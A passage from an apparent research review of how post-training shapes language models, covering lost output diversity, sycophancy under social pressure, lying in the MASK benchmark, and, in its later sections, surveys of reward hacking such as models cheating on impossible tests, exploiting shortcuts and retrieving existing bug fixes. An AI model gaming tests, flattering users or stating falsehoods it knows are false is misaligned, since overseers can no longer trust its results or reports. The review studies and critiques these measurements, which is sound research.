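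Fine-tuning removed more diversity than DPO in both lineages that had both stages, though DPO accounted for about a third of the total loss in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's small effect in Think to how little diversity was left to remove. But DPO removed 37% of the diversity that remained in Instruct and only 11% of what remained in Think, so this explanation works only if diversity has a floor that Think had already reached. The two lineages ended with similar levels of diversity, which is some evidence for such a floor.

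Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early drop in diversity to its narrow fine-tuning data. This is plausible because a model that imitates two teachers will learn their habits. But comparing Think with Instruct doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct began its fine-tuning from a different model. As with sycophancy, preference training may also have contributed indirectly, since one of the two teachers, DeepSeek-R1, had undergone it.

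Other pipelines lose diversity at other stages. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) found that fine-tuning hardly changed the diversity of stories from an earlier OLMo model, while DPO made their sentence structures less varied and their wording more varied. Karouzos and colleagues report that *Mind the Gap* (2025) found the steepest drop in storytelling diversity at the DPO stage. Preference training therefore explains some of the lost diversity in other models, even though it does not explain all of the loss in OLMo 3.

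The OLMo 3 results also show that wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. On story prompts, the Think lineage's score for diverse wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final model, while its score for diverse meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model still preferred the final model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

RL on checkable tasks preserved most diversity in the RL-Zero models, but these models improved less. They solved 50% to 61% of school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. This kind of training can still narrow answers sharply on particular tasks. As the last stage of Instruct's training, it removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's on the same math problems.

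Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, to test whether the reasoning format was limiting the diversity of their answers. Accuracy fell on all six tasks with checkable answers, but diversity did not recover.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Mistakes add to diversity, so a model can become less diverse by making fewer of them. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured what share of the lost diversity was also missing among correct answers. The share was 83% on instructions with checkable requirements and 57% to 64% on mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, it was 38% and less than 10%.

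The narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of sampling several answers to a problem and taking the most common one. This common practice works best when the samples don't all share the same mistake. On school math problems, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4, though Think had only 7 points left to gain. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison between an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning, because both started at about 49%. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for Think, and the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse as Think's.

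Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that only diversity among good answers is useful. They gave models 108 descriptions of program inputs and let them write any program that could process the input described. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two valid programs as different if their results differed.

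By this standard, preference-tuned models were more diverse than both base models and fine-tuned ones. But among valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than fine-tuned ones. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid and all 8 differ, while a preference-tuned model writes 28 valid programs that include 14 different ones. The preference-tuned model gives the user more to choose from, although half of its valid programs are repeats.

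One of the paper's two formulas for programs can give misleading scores because it compares programs in pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score 52%, while one that wrote 32 identical working programs would score zero. This could favor either kind of model, depending on how many of its programs work. The formula for stories avoids this problem by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of each, and preference-tuned models also scored higher on that formula. However, GPT-4.1 mini judged the quality of the stories, and it may favor the polished style that preference training produces.

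### Larger and smaller models

In tests with NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones. The larger models were better when a user needed only one answer, but their advantage shrank as the user asked for more. All of these models had been through post-training, and the researchers did not test its effects, so the trend may not come from preference training.

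Guo and colleagues found a different pattern in stories from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Diversity of wording rose with size, diversity of meaning stayed the same, and diversity of sentence structure peaked at 7 billion parameters. These results don't support the claim that larger models are often less diverse, for which Karouzos and colleagues cite the paper. Guo and colleagues also compared one story for each of many prompts, whereas NoveltyBench compares ten answers to the same prompt. A larger model could write a more distinctive story for each prompt and still repeat that story when asked again.

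Other results don't follow a simple trend either. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) counted 100 distinct options from a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 from one with 70 billion and 54 from one with 405 billion. Shypula and colleagues compared models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to models with 70 billion from the same families. The larger models' stories were more diverse when the score included quality, but slightly less diverse when it did not. This difference in scoring may explain part of the disagreement, since NoveltyBench's count of distinct answers also ignores quality.

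Some narrowing begins before post-training. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared models' continuations of a text with the continuations in their training data. Pythia base models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were substantially less diverse than the data, as were smaller models. OLMo 3 7B was 12% less diverse even when the researchers sampled directly from its probabilities.

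### The same recipe at two sizes

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested Tülu 3 before and after preference training, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used tasks in which a good player must be unpredictable, so their results measure how evenly a model spreads its choices rather than how many good ideas it has.

In rock paper scissors, models played against a program that had access to the probability of each move and chose the move that beats the most likely one. In hide and seek, models picked a hiding place and the program searched the most likely spot. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly unpredictable player would score 0 in rock paper scissors and 71.4 in hide and seek.

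| Game | Model size | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock paper scissors | 8B | −21.6 | −25.4 | −34.9 | −9.5 |
| Rock paper scissors | 70B | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −12.7 |
| Hide and seek | 8B | 33.8 | −18.2 | −50.0 | −31.8 |
| Hide and seek | 70B | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −36.4 |

After DPO, the larger model did better than the smaller one in hide and seek and about equally well in rock paper scissors. But DPO lowered the larger model's score slightly more in both games, so the effect added by preference training grew with size even though the overall fault did not. The increases are small, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

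Whether post-training as a whole reduced diversity more in the larger model depended on the recipe. From the base model to the finished Tülu 3, the loss of diversity was almost the same at both sizes, at 18.5 points for the smaller model and 18.6 for the larger in rock paper scissors, and 89.0 and 84.6 in hide and seek. With Meta's recipe for the same base models, the larger model lost more diversity than the smaller one, with losses of 35.1 points versus 15.3 in rock paper scissors and 89.0 versus 46.8 in hide and seek.

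West and Potts also asked the models for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. When the models gave one number at a time, the answers from every 70-billion-parameter version, including the base model, were less evenly spread than those from its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. The post-trained versions strongly favored 7.

In sequences of ten numbers, by contrast, DPO greatly worsened the spread in the small model and hardly changed it in the large one. The large model's stable spread does not show that it chose numbers randomly. Random sequences of this length most often contain three repeats, but those from post-trained models most often contained none. Avoiding repeats evens out how often each number appears but makes the next number easier to guess.

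*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, noted that nobody had thoroughly compared how fine-tuned and preference-trained models change with scale. Kirk and colleagues had run experiments on five sizes of OPT, an older family of open models, but these models performed worse in general and may be a poor guide to current ones. A good test on current models would train several sizes on the same preference pairs, match how far each policy moves in KL divergence, and count distinct good answers to the same prompt before and after preference training. No comparison of newer models described here does all of this.

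### Sameness across models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, with 50 answers per model to each request. It measured the similarity between answers with an embedding model, which scores unrelated answers between 0.1 and 0.2. For the 25 models it describes in detail, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

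Similar answers are thus common across models from different developers, but most of the 25 models were the strongest or largest in their families, so the comparison can't show whether similarity changes with model size. Jiang and colleagues don't establish the cause. Shared pretraining data, preference training and training on other models' answers could all contribute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request get high embedding similarity scores even when their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this effect doesn't explain all of the similarity. The original study also had no human answers for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might pick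 the same few images too.

That metaphor was the original study's main example. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, and the rest used many other images. Compared with answers on 11 other topics, those about time were among the least diverse. These results weaken the claim that models share only one or two ideas, but they confirm that one idea is much more common than the others across models.

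### Models that are too varied

Skobelev and colleagues compared models directly with people. They used the probability that two independent answers to the same question match:

C = Σ (probability of each answer)².

If people choose evenly among four options, C is 0.25. If a model gives one option a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%, C is 0.52. The ratio of the model's C to the people's C is about 2.1, which means the model's answers are too uniform. A ratio below 1 would mean they are too varied.

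On three large opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth started close to 1. On programming problems, two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the typical ratio toward 1, whether it started above or below. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level on every survey. The model that started closest to 1 became much too uniform when trained on very few examples, but recovered with more.

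These models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them separately for each survey and for the programming problems. The experiment shows that fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's answers uniform, but a general assistant might still lose human-like diversity after preference training.

### More preference data

None of these studies varies only the number of preference pairs. The two OLMo 3 lineages used similar numbers of pairs, about 200,000 for Think and 260,000 for Instruct, yet DPO removed 4 points of diversity in one and 23 in the other. The number of pairs therefore doesn't by itself determine how much diversity is lost.

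More preference pairs may not help. Skobelev and colleagues distinguish errors caused by too little data, which shrink as the data grow, from narrowing built into the preference objective, which does not. They also cite evidence that labelers prefer conventional answers even among equally correct ones. A reward model trained on more data would learn this preference more accurately.

A small poetry contest run by West and Potts suggests how people's preferences could make a model's creative writing less original. People compared poems by a 70-billion-parameter base model with poems by two post-trained versions. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but people liked its poem best on only one. Their overall preferences correlated somewhat with how pleasant the poems were (rank correlation 0.34) and hardly at all with how original they were (−0.08). Preference data from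 these judges would teach a model to write pleasant poems rather than original ones.

Reward models could further reduce diversity by giving different scores to equally good answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models agreed less with people when the answers were similar in quality. Some of that drop is a statistical effect, because correlations tend to weaken when the range of quality is narrow. But if a reward model gives different scores to two answers that people like equally, training will still favor the higher-scoring one.

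### Restoring diversity

The easiest remedy is to change how people use a finished model. Guo and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, and got more varied wording but no consistent change in meaning. Jiang and colleagues combined a high temperature with min-p sampling, which drops words much less likely than the top choice, but similarity was still above 0.8 in 61% of comparisons.

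Results on whether prompting increases diversity are mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably made answers more diverse, while Guo and colleagues saw little change when they told models to be "as creative as possible". But they compared stories for different prompts, so they could have missed an increase in diversity among answers to the same prompt. A prompt can plausibly bring out more of the less common ideas, since these already appear in ordinary samples. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone, but the only such change they tested was turning off the model's reasoning.

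*Mind the Gap* proposes conformative decoding, which uses the more diverse base model to guide the post-trained model as it generates text. This requires access to both models, which users of most commercial systems don't have.

Developers can also draw their fine-tuning examples from more sources. When OLMo 3's developers retrained the narrow Think model on broader data to make Instruct, the model typically regained about 40% of its lost diversity. DPO then removed much of that gain, and Instruct ended up slightly less diverse than Think. Broader fine-tuning data may therefore do little to restore diversity unless developers also change the preference stage, for example by adding a reward bonus for rare good answers, as GX-Chen and colleagues proposed.

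## Surveys of released models from different families

Surveys give many released models the same test and measure how often each one shows a fault. Someone choosing between finished chat models needs to know this rate, regardless of which training stage caused the fault. Surveys can include leading commercial models, whose developers don't release checkpoints from earlier in training, and they cover a wider range of capability than most training experiments. But they don't show how much of a fault comes from preference training, and they often can't show whether two models differ because of their size.

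### Why a trend across families can mislead

A model family is a set of models that one developer releases together in several sizes, such as Qwen2.5. Each family has its own pretraining data and post-training recipe, so a comparison across families mixes the effect of size with the effects of other differences between the families. The table gives an invented example.

| Model | Parameters | Sycophancy |
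|---|---|---|
| Family A, small | 1B | 40% |
| Family A, large | 4B | 30% |
| Family B, small | 16B | 60% |
| Family B, large | 64B | 50% |

Within each family, the larger model is 10 points less sycophantic. But a straight line fitted to all four models shows sycophancy rising by 6 points with each fourfold increase in size, because the more sycophantic family also has the larger models. A researcher who looked only at this line would wrongly conclude that size makes models more sycophantic.

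Comparing sizes within each family avoids this mistake but leaves other problems. Developers often train their small models to imitate their large ones, a method called distillation. A small model can then pick up the large one's behavior, which makes the sizes look more alike than if the developer had trained them independently. Newer models also tend to be more capable, so if developers learn to correct a fault, it will seem to fade with capability even if capability did nothing to reduce it.

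Scaffolds, the software that gives models their tools and carries out their commands, further complicate surveys of agents. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test with shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, classified 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. The models ran in three different scaffolds, so, as the paper acknowledges, differences between models are hard to separate from differences between scaffolds.

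### How firmly a model holds the truth

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) dealt with several of these problems by testing models in matched groups. The researchers used 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer. For each model, they kept only questions that it answered correctly without pressure and could also answer in its own words at least once in 20 attempts. A model that changed its answer under pressure had therefore already shown that it knew the correct one.

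They then applied 13 kinds of pressure. Eight endorsed the wrong answer. In four of these, the endorsement came from a user, with a different level of certainty each time. In the other four, it came from a majority, a random person or an expert, or came with the offer of a bribe. The other five were controls that added social context without endorsing an answer, such as a user who mentions being a professor.

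The controls changed fewer than 1% of answers. An expert's endorsement changed 55%, a random person's 46% and a majority's 21%. When the user endorsed the wrong answer, the rate rose from 17% for a very unsure user to 47% for a very sure one. Differences in how the pressure is worded could therefore be enough to produce very different rates in two surveys of the same models.

To explain why models differ, De Marez and colleagues split each result into two parts. The first is the truth margin, which measures how strongly a model favors the correct answer before any pressure:

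S₀ = log P(correct) − log P(wrong).

The second is the push, how far the pressure lowers that margin. It equals S₀ − S₁, where S₁ is the margin under pressure. The model changes its answer when the push is larger than the truth margin.

A margin of 2 means the model gives the correct answer a probability of 88%, and a margin of 4 means 98%. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also distinguishes between resisting the pressure and merely starting with a larger margin, because a flip rate alone can't show which occurred.

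The difference between any two models under pressure is then the sum of two terms:

difference in S₁ = difference in truth margin − difference in push.

Among models with no post-training, the largest model in each family typically had a truth margin 2.9 units higher than the smallest, but pressure also moved its margin about 0.9 units further. Among instruction-tuned models, the largest model's margin was 7.7 units higher and pressure moved it 1.4 units less. Larger instruction-tuned models therefore resisted pressure better, and their flip rates fell clearly with size.

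Under pressure, the larger base model favored the correct answer more strongly than the smaller one in 81% of comparisons, but the flip rates of base models showed no clear trend with size. Many of the improvements were on answers that both models or neither would have changed, so they didn't affect the flip rate.

### Post-training helps large models more reliably than small ones

De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned versions of the same size, testing each model under the kind of pressure that worked best on it. The instruction-tuned version resisted better in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions were pairs of models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair.

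Among pairs below 7 billion parameters, instruction tuning raised flip rates by a median of 42 points in the models it made worse and lowered them by a median of only 9 points in the models it improved. Above that size, it lowered flip rates consistently enough that chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.006).

Only two of the six families, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, had a size at which post-training turned from harmful to helpful and stayed helpful in larger models. In the other four, the effect went back and forth between harmful and helpful as size increased. De Marez and colleagues treat the 7-billion-parameter dividing line as a summary of their sample.

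Size was still the best predictor of a model's vulnerability. Size, type of training and family together explained about 59% of the variation in worst-case flip rates (95% interval: 39% to 78%). Nearly two-thirds of the explained variation was due to size, including the way size changes the effect of post-training.

Instruction tuning made models change fewer answers under pressure, mainly by raising the truth margin, which is how strongly a model favors the true answer. On the same questions, base models changed 23.3% of their answers under pressure and instruction-tuned models changed 16.3%. The typical margin was 10.75 units higher in the instruction-tuned models. Pressure moved their margins 2.67 units further, but those margins also spanned a range almost four times as wide. After adjusting for this spread, De Marez and colleagues found no reliable difference in how far pressure moved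 the two types of model. They conclude that instruction tuning made models surer of the truth but did not make them less responsive to pressure.

That result is less reassuring given the evidence on calibration. Post-training often makes models more confident in their answers, right or wrong. The survey kept only questions that the models initially answered correctly, where extra confidence is useful. When a model is wrong, the same confidence could make it harder for a user to correct. De Marez and colleagues also warn that training a model to be less overconfident might make it easier to talk out of correct answers, although nobody has tested this.

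The average benefit is also uncertain. The comparison of base and instruction-tuned models used only 87 different questions. The 7-point drop remains clear after accounting for the choice of questions, but not after accounting for the choice of models, because the effect varies so much with model size.

The survey provides little evidence about preference training in particular, because "instruction-tuned" covers everything a developer did after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning and any RL on checkable tasks. Only OLMo 2 had published versions from each stage at matching sizes, and De Marez and colleagues did not analyze those stages separately. Comparisons of training stages, such as the one by Yang and colleagues, suggest that another stage often changes sycophancy more than preference training does.

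### Longer conversations and expert claims

Other surveys also find that larger models within a family are harder to sway. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In one scenario, the model had to defend an assigned position in a debate while the user kept disagreeing without giving reasons. In another, the user's questions assumed a stereotype, and in a third they rested on a false premise. GPT-4o judged when the model gave way.

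In the debates, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters held out for an average of 0.83, 3.65 and 4.90 turns, respectively. Size helped much less in the other scenarios. From the smallest model to the largest, the average rose from 0.72 to 1.32 turns against stereotypes and from 1.93 to 2.35 turns against false premises. Larger models may have improved more in debates partly because they are better at following the instruction to defend a position, which the other two scenarios did not include.

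This survey also included base models, which the researchers prompted with example conversations. The table shows how often each model kept its position after the user's first objection in a debate.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 15% | −57 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 98% | −2 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 100% | +11 points |
| Llama 8B | 94% | 45% | −49 points |
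| Llama 70B | 100% | 99% | −1 point |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 86% | −5 points |

Post-training did the most damage to small models and little or none to the largest ones, as in the survey by De Marez and colleagues. But Hong and colleagues noticed that base models often repeated the same reply in every later turn. This repetition keeps a model's position unchanged without showing any resistance, so the results may exaggerate the damage from post-training.

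In the stereotype scenario, by contrast, post-training made Qwen2.5 and Llama models of every size give in sooner, by 0.3 to 0.7 turns, and the reduction was not clearly smaller in larger models. Gemma 2 models resisted longer after post-training. With false premises, post-training did not consistently help or hurt. Hong and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies sycophancy, while De Marez and colleagues describe the same survey as finding no clear effect. Both descriptions are too simple, because the effect depended on the scenario and the model family.

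Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice exam questions, once plainly and once with a supposed expert's claim that a wrong option was correct. They report how often each model chose the expert's option. This includes cases where the model would have chosen that option anyway, which could make less accurate models look more sycophantic. To correct for this, the last column of the table uses the paper's detailed counts to include only questions that the model first answered correctly.

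| Model | Accuracy without the claim | Chooses expert's wrong answer | Gives up a correct answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 69% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48% | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 18% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 1% |

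Sycophancy fell steeply with size in both open families, with or without the correction. The OpenAI models show that release date matters too. GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive model released more than a year after GPT-4, was less accurate than GPT-4 on these questions but gave up correct answers about a tenth as often. Neither size nor knowledge can explain this difference, so the most likely cause is a change in training.

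Reasoning before answering may also matter. The version of Grok 4 Fast that reasons first chose the expert's wrong answer 8% of the time, compared with 33% for the version that doesn't. Celebi and colleagues attribute the low rates of recent models to training that targets sycophancy, but their survey contains no information about how developers trained those models.

Not every survey finds that size helps. De Marez and colleagues cite Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who found no clear link between size and sycophancy across families when models answered scientific questions under pressure. They also cite Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024), who found that larger Llama 2 chat models were more easily influenced by explanations attached to multiple-choice answers. In the first study, differences between families could be hiding a trend within each family. The second compares models within one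 family, so it is a real exception. One possible reason is that larger models understand explanations better and so are more easily persuaded by them, which would not apply to claims made without an explanation.

### Knowing the truth and telling it

A model can also state something false, even when it can give the correct answer, because a user or an operator wants it to. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The MASK Benchmark* with two prompts about the same fact. The first was a neutral question, which established the model's belief. The second gave the model a reason to misstate that belief, for example in a press statement. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, whether or not that belief was correct.

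Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (correlation −0.60). Ren and colleagues conclude that scale makes models more accurate but not more honest.

The scoring may account for some of the negative correlation. If a model gives inconsistent answers to the neutral questions, the test treats it as having no belief and doesn't count its statement as a lie. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were consistent more often, so more of their statements could count as lies. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 50% of questions and lies on 50% of those, while a large model has one on 90% and lies on 40% of those. The small model's lie rate is 25% and the large one's is 36%, even though the large model is less likely to contradict a belief it holds.

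The correlation also pools different families, so it could reflect which developers trained the largest models. Lie rates varied widely among large models, from 28% for Llama 3.1 405B to 63% for Grok 2, with DeepSeek-V3 at 54%. Ren and colleagues infer that developers' design and fine-tuning choices matter more for honesty than the abilities models gain from pretraining.

Their result is compatible with the evidence that larger models resist false claims better. In the survey by De Marez and colleagues, the model was not asked to mislead anyone, and firm knowledge helped it keep the right answer. In this test, the model has to refuse part of a task, and knowing the truth doesn't give it a reason to refuse. A larger model may even be better at writing the misleading statement requested.

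### Why surveys of reward hacking disagree

Some researchers assume that reward hacking gets worse as models improve. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to explain why. They argue that a reward compresses many human goals into one score, so very different answers can earn the same reward, and that stronger optimization finds the answers that earn it with the least effort.

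In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reviewed recent evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He finds that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways, but he says the evidence is mixed on whether they hack more often. Two of the surveys he reviews found more hacking in more capable models, except among Claude models in one and GPT models in the other, while a third survey found less.

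SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues, measured the gap between models' results on visible and hidden tests, and found smaller gaps in models with higher MMLU scores. But every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was almost the same as the share of hidden tests a model failed. Weaker models fail more hidden tests even when they work honestly. The trend is therefore good evidence that stronger models write software that works better, but only weak evidence that they are more honest.

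Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by using tests that contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more often, except that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

This measure has the opposite weakness, because a model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. If two models each try to cheat on half of the tasks, and the weaker one succeeds in 40% of its attempts and the stronger one in 90%, their measured cheating rates are 20% and 45%. Because a gap between visible and hidden test results tends to make weak models look worse and a count of successful cheating tends to make them look better, the two surveys could report opposite trends even if capability had no effect on a model's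 willingness to cheat.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, used a measure that depends less on whether an attempt succeeds. He gave 13 models long tasks with both honest solutions and shortcuts, then used fixed rules to flag exploits in the logs of their actions. A run could count as both correct and exploitative. When he checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, he disagreed with only three of the flags and found no missed cases.

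By this measure, the rates ran from 0% to 13.9%. Across the 13 models in his results, they were only weakly correlated with how often a model completed its tasks (about 0.26). Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of its tasks and never used a shortcut on the standard tasks, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% and used a shortcut in 11.8% of cases.

### What counts as hacking

The third kind of survey examines how agents reached their answers on existing benchmarks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit that the coding-tool company Cursor published in June 2026. The audit used SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software bugs that programmers have already fixed. In 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. Its score fell sharply once Cursor restricted access to the internet and the code's history.

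That 63% is a share of successes, not of all attempts, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the other surveys. If a model attempts 100 tasks, succeeds on 50 and retrieves the fix for 30 of those, the share is 60% of successes but 30% of attempts.

Faulty tasks could raise the figure further. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If agents can't pass some of these tasks honestly, the agents that pass them will mostly have looked up the accepted answer, so the successes will include more retrieved fixes than on a sound benchmark.

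Researchers also disagree about whether looking up a fix is cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, even if the prompt didn't forbid the method and the model had no way of knowing. Looking up a fix counts as cheating under that definition because the evaluator wanted to measure programming skill. A definition that required a model to break an explicit rule would give a lower cheating rate for the same runs. NIST's definition is the right one for deciding whether a benchmark score is valid, but it is less useful for judging whether a model would disregard its user's wishes.

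### Harder tasks, more shortcuts

A model's cheating rate can vary widely between tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the impossible tasks in a set based on large software projects and 2.9% of those in a set based on short programming puzzles. Any ranking of models by cheating rate therefore depends on which tasks the researchers chose.

Thaman tested the effect of difficulty directly by making a harder version of each task, which took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts. Honest solutions typically took 23 steps with tools instead of 12. The table shows the rates for some of the models.

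| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models used shortcuts more often on the harder tasks. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually, but the pattern across all the models is unlikely to be due to chance. Thaman concludes that models take shortcuts when honest work becomes complicated enough compared with the shortcut.

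SpecBench shows a similar pattern with longer programs. The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program length, among the runs where that gap was largest. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as more hacking, but longer programs are also harder to get right, so ordinary mistakes must account for some of it.

If models take more shortcuts on harder tasks, newer models should take fewer on a fixed benchmark, because its tasks are easier for them. That improvement may not carry over to real use, since people tend to give stronger models harder work. None of these surveys compared models on tasks that were equally hard for each model, so they can't show whether capability itself makes a model more likely to cheat.

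Instructions can affect cheating rates as much as task difficulty does. GPT-5 cheated on more than 85% of one set of impossible puzzles under the two loosest prompts, but on only 1% under the strictest, which included an instruction to stop and report any faulty test. The strictest prompt lowered o3's rate only to 33%. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that stressed valid methods reduced hacking by only 6.2 percentage points.

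A small change in a survey's setup can even reverse which model ranks as more honest. When Zhong and colleagues gave models impossible tasks from large software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. When the models could stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate fell to 9%, while Opus 4.1's fell much less.

### Families and training recipes

The exceptions that Rogero lists come from different developers on different tests. On the impossible tasks, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, while OpenAI's newer models showed less improvement. In Cursor's audit, according to Rogero, more capable models generally hacked more, except for GPT models. A developer can reduce one kind of hacking without reducing another, so a trend within a family may apply only to the kind the survey tested.

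Thaman's results agree with the first pattern. Among five OpenAI models, the rate rose from 0.9% in GPT-4o to between 6.8% and 11.8% in the models trained to reason. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 0.6% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.9% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to zero in the two Claude 4.5 models. If capability alone determined the rate, the Claude 4.5 models should have had the highest rate in their family.

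He attributes the differences mainly to how much of a model's post-training was reinforcement learning. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture, pretraining and size (671 billion parameters). V3, whose post-training relied mostly on supervised fine-tuning, used shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. The gap was similar in all four types of task.

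Size can't explain the more than twentyfold difference between the two models, because they are the same size. But their training differs in more than one way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The evidence from other companies is weaker, because Thaman could verify the training documentation only for DeepSeek. For the rest, he had to infer which models relied most on reinforcement learning.

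The comparison also provides little evidence against preference training. R1-Zero was trained with RL on checkable tasks and had no preference training, yet it had the highest rate of any model in the survey.

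## Evidence from frontier models in testing and use

Surveys can rank commercial models by how often they misbehave, but they can't show how misbehavior changes with parameter count, because the leading companies keep those counts secret. Companies publish safety reports, called system cards, with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship of a family of three, Terra as a capable lower-cost model, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. Readers can guess from these descriptions which model is largest, but can't work out its parameter count.

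Parameter counts would be a poor guide to capability even if companies published them, because much of what a model can do comes from later training. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text before post-training begins, also leaves this out. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), which attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The two models' side effects also differed. In Thaman's benchmark, o3 took shortcuts far more often than GPT-4o, although a curve based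 on pretraining would have predicted the same rate for both.

A product name may also cover several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each conversation to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals that include which responses users prefer, so users could notice a change in behavior even if neither model had changed.

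The available evidence consists of comparisons between successive releases, tests by outside groups and, in one case, copies of a model that OpenAI saved during a single training run. Most of it measures the level of a fault in a finished model, not how much preference training contributed to it.

### Sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5

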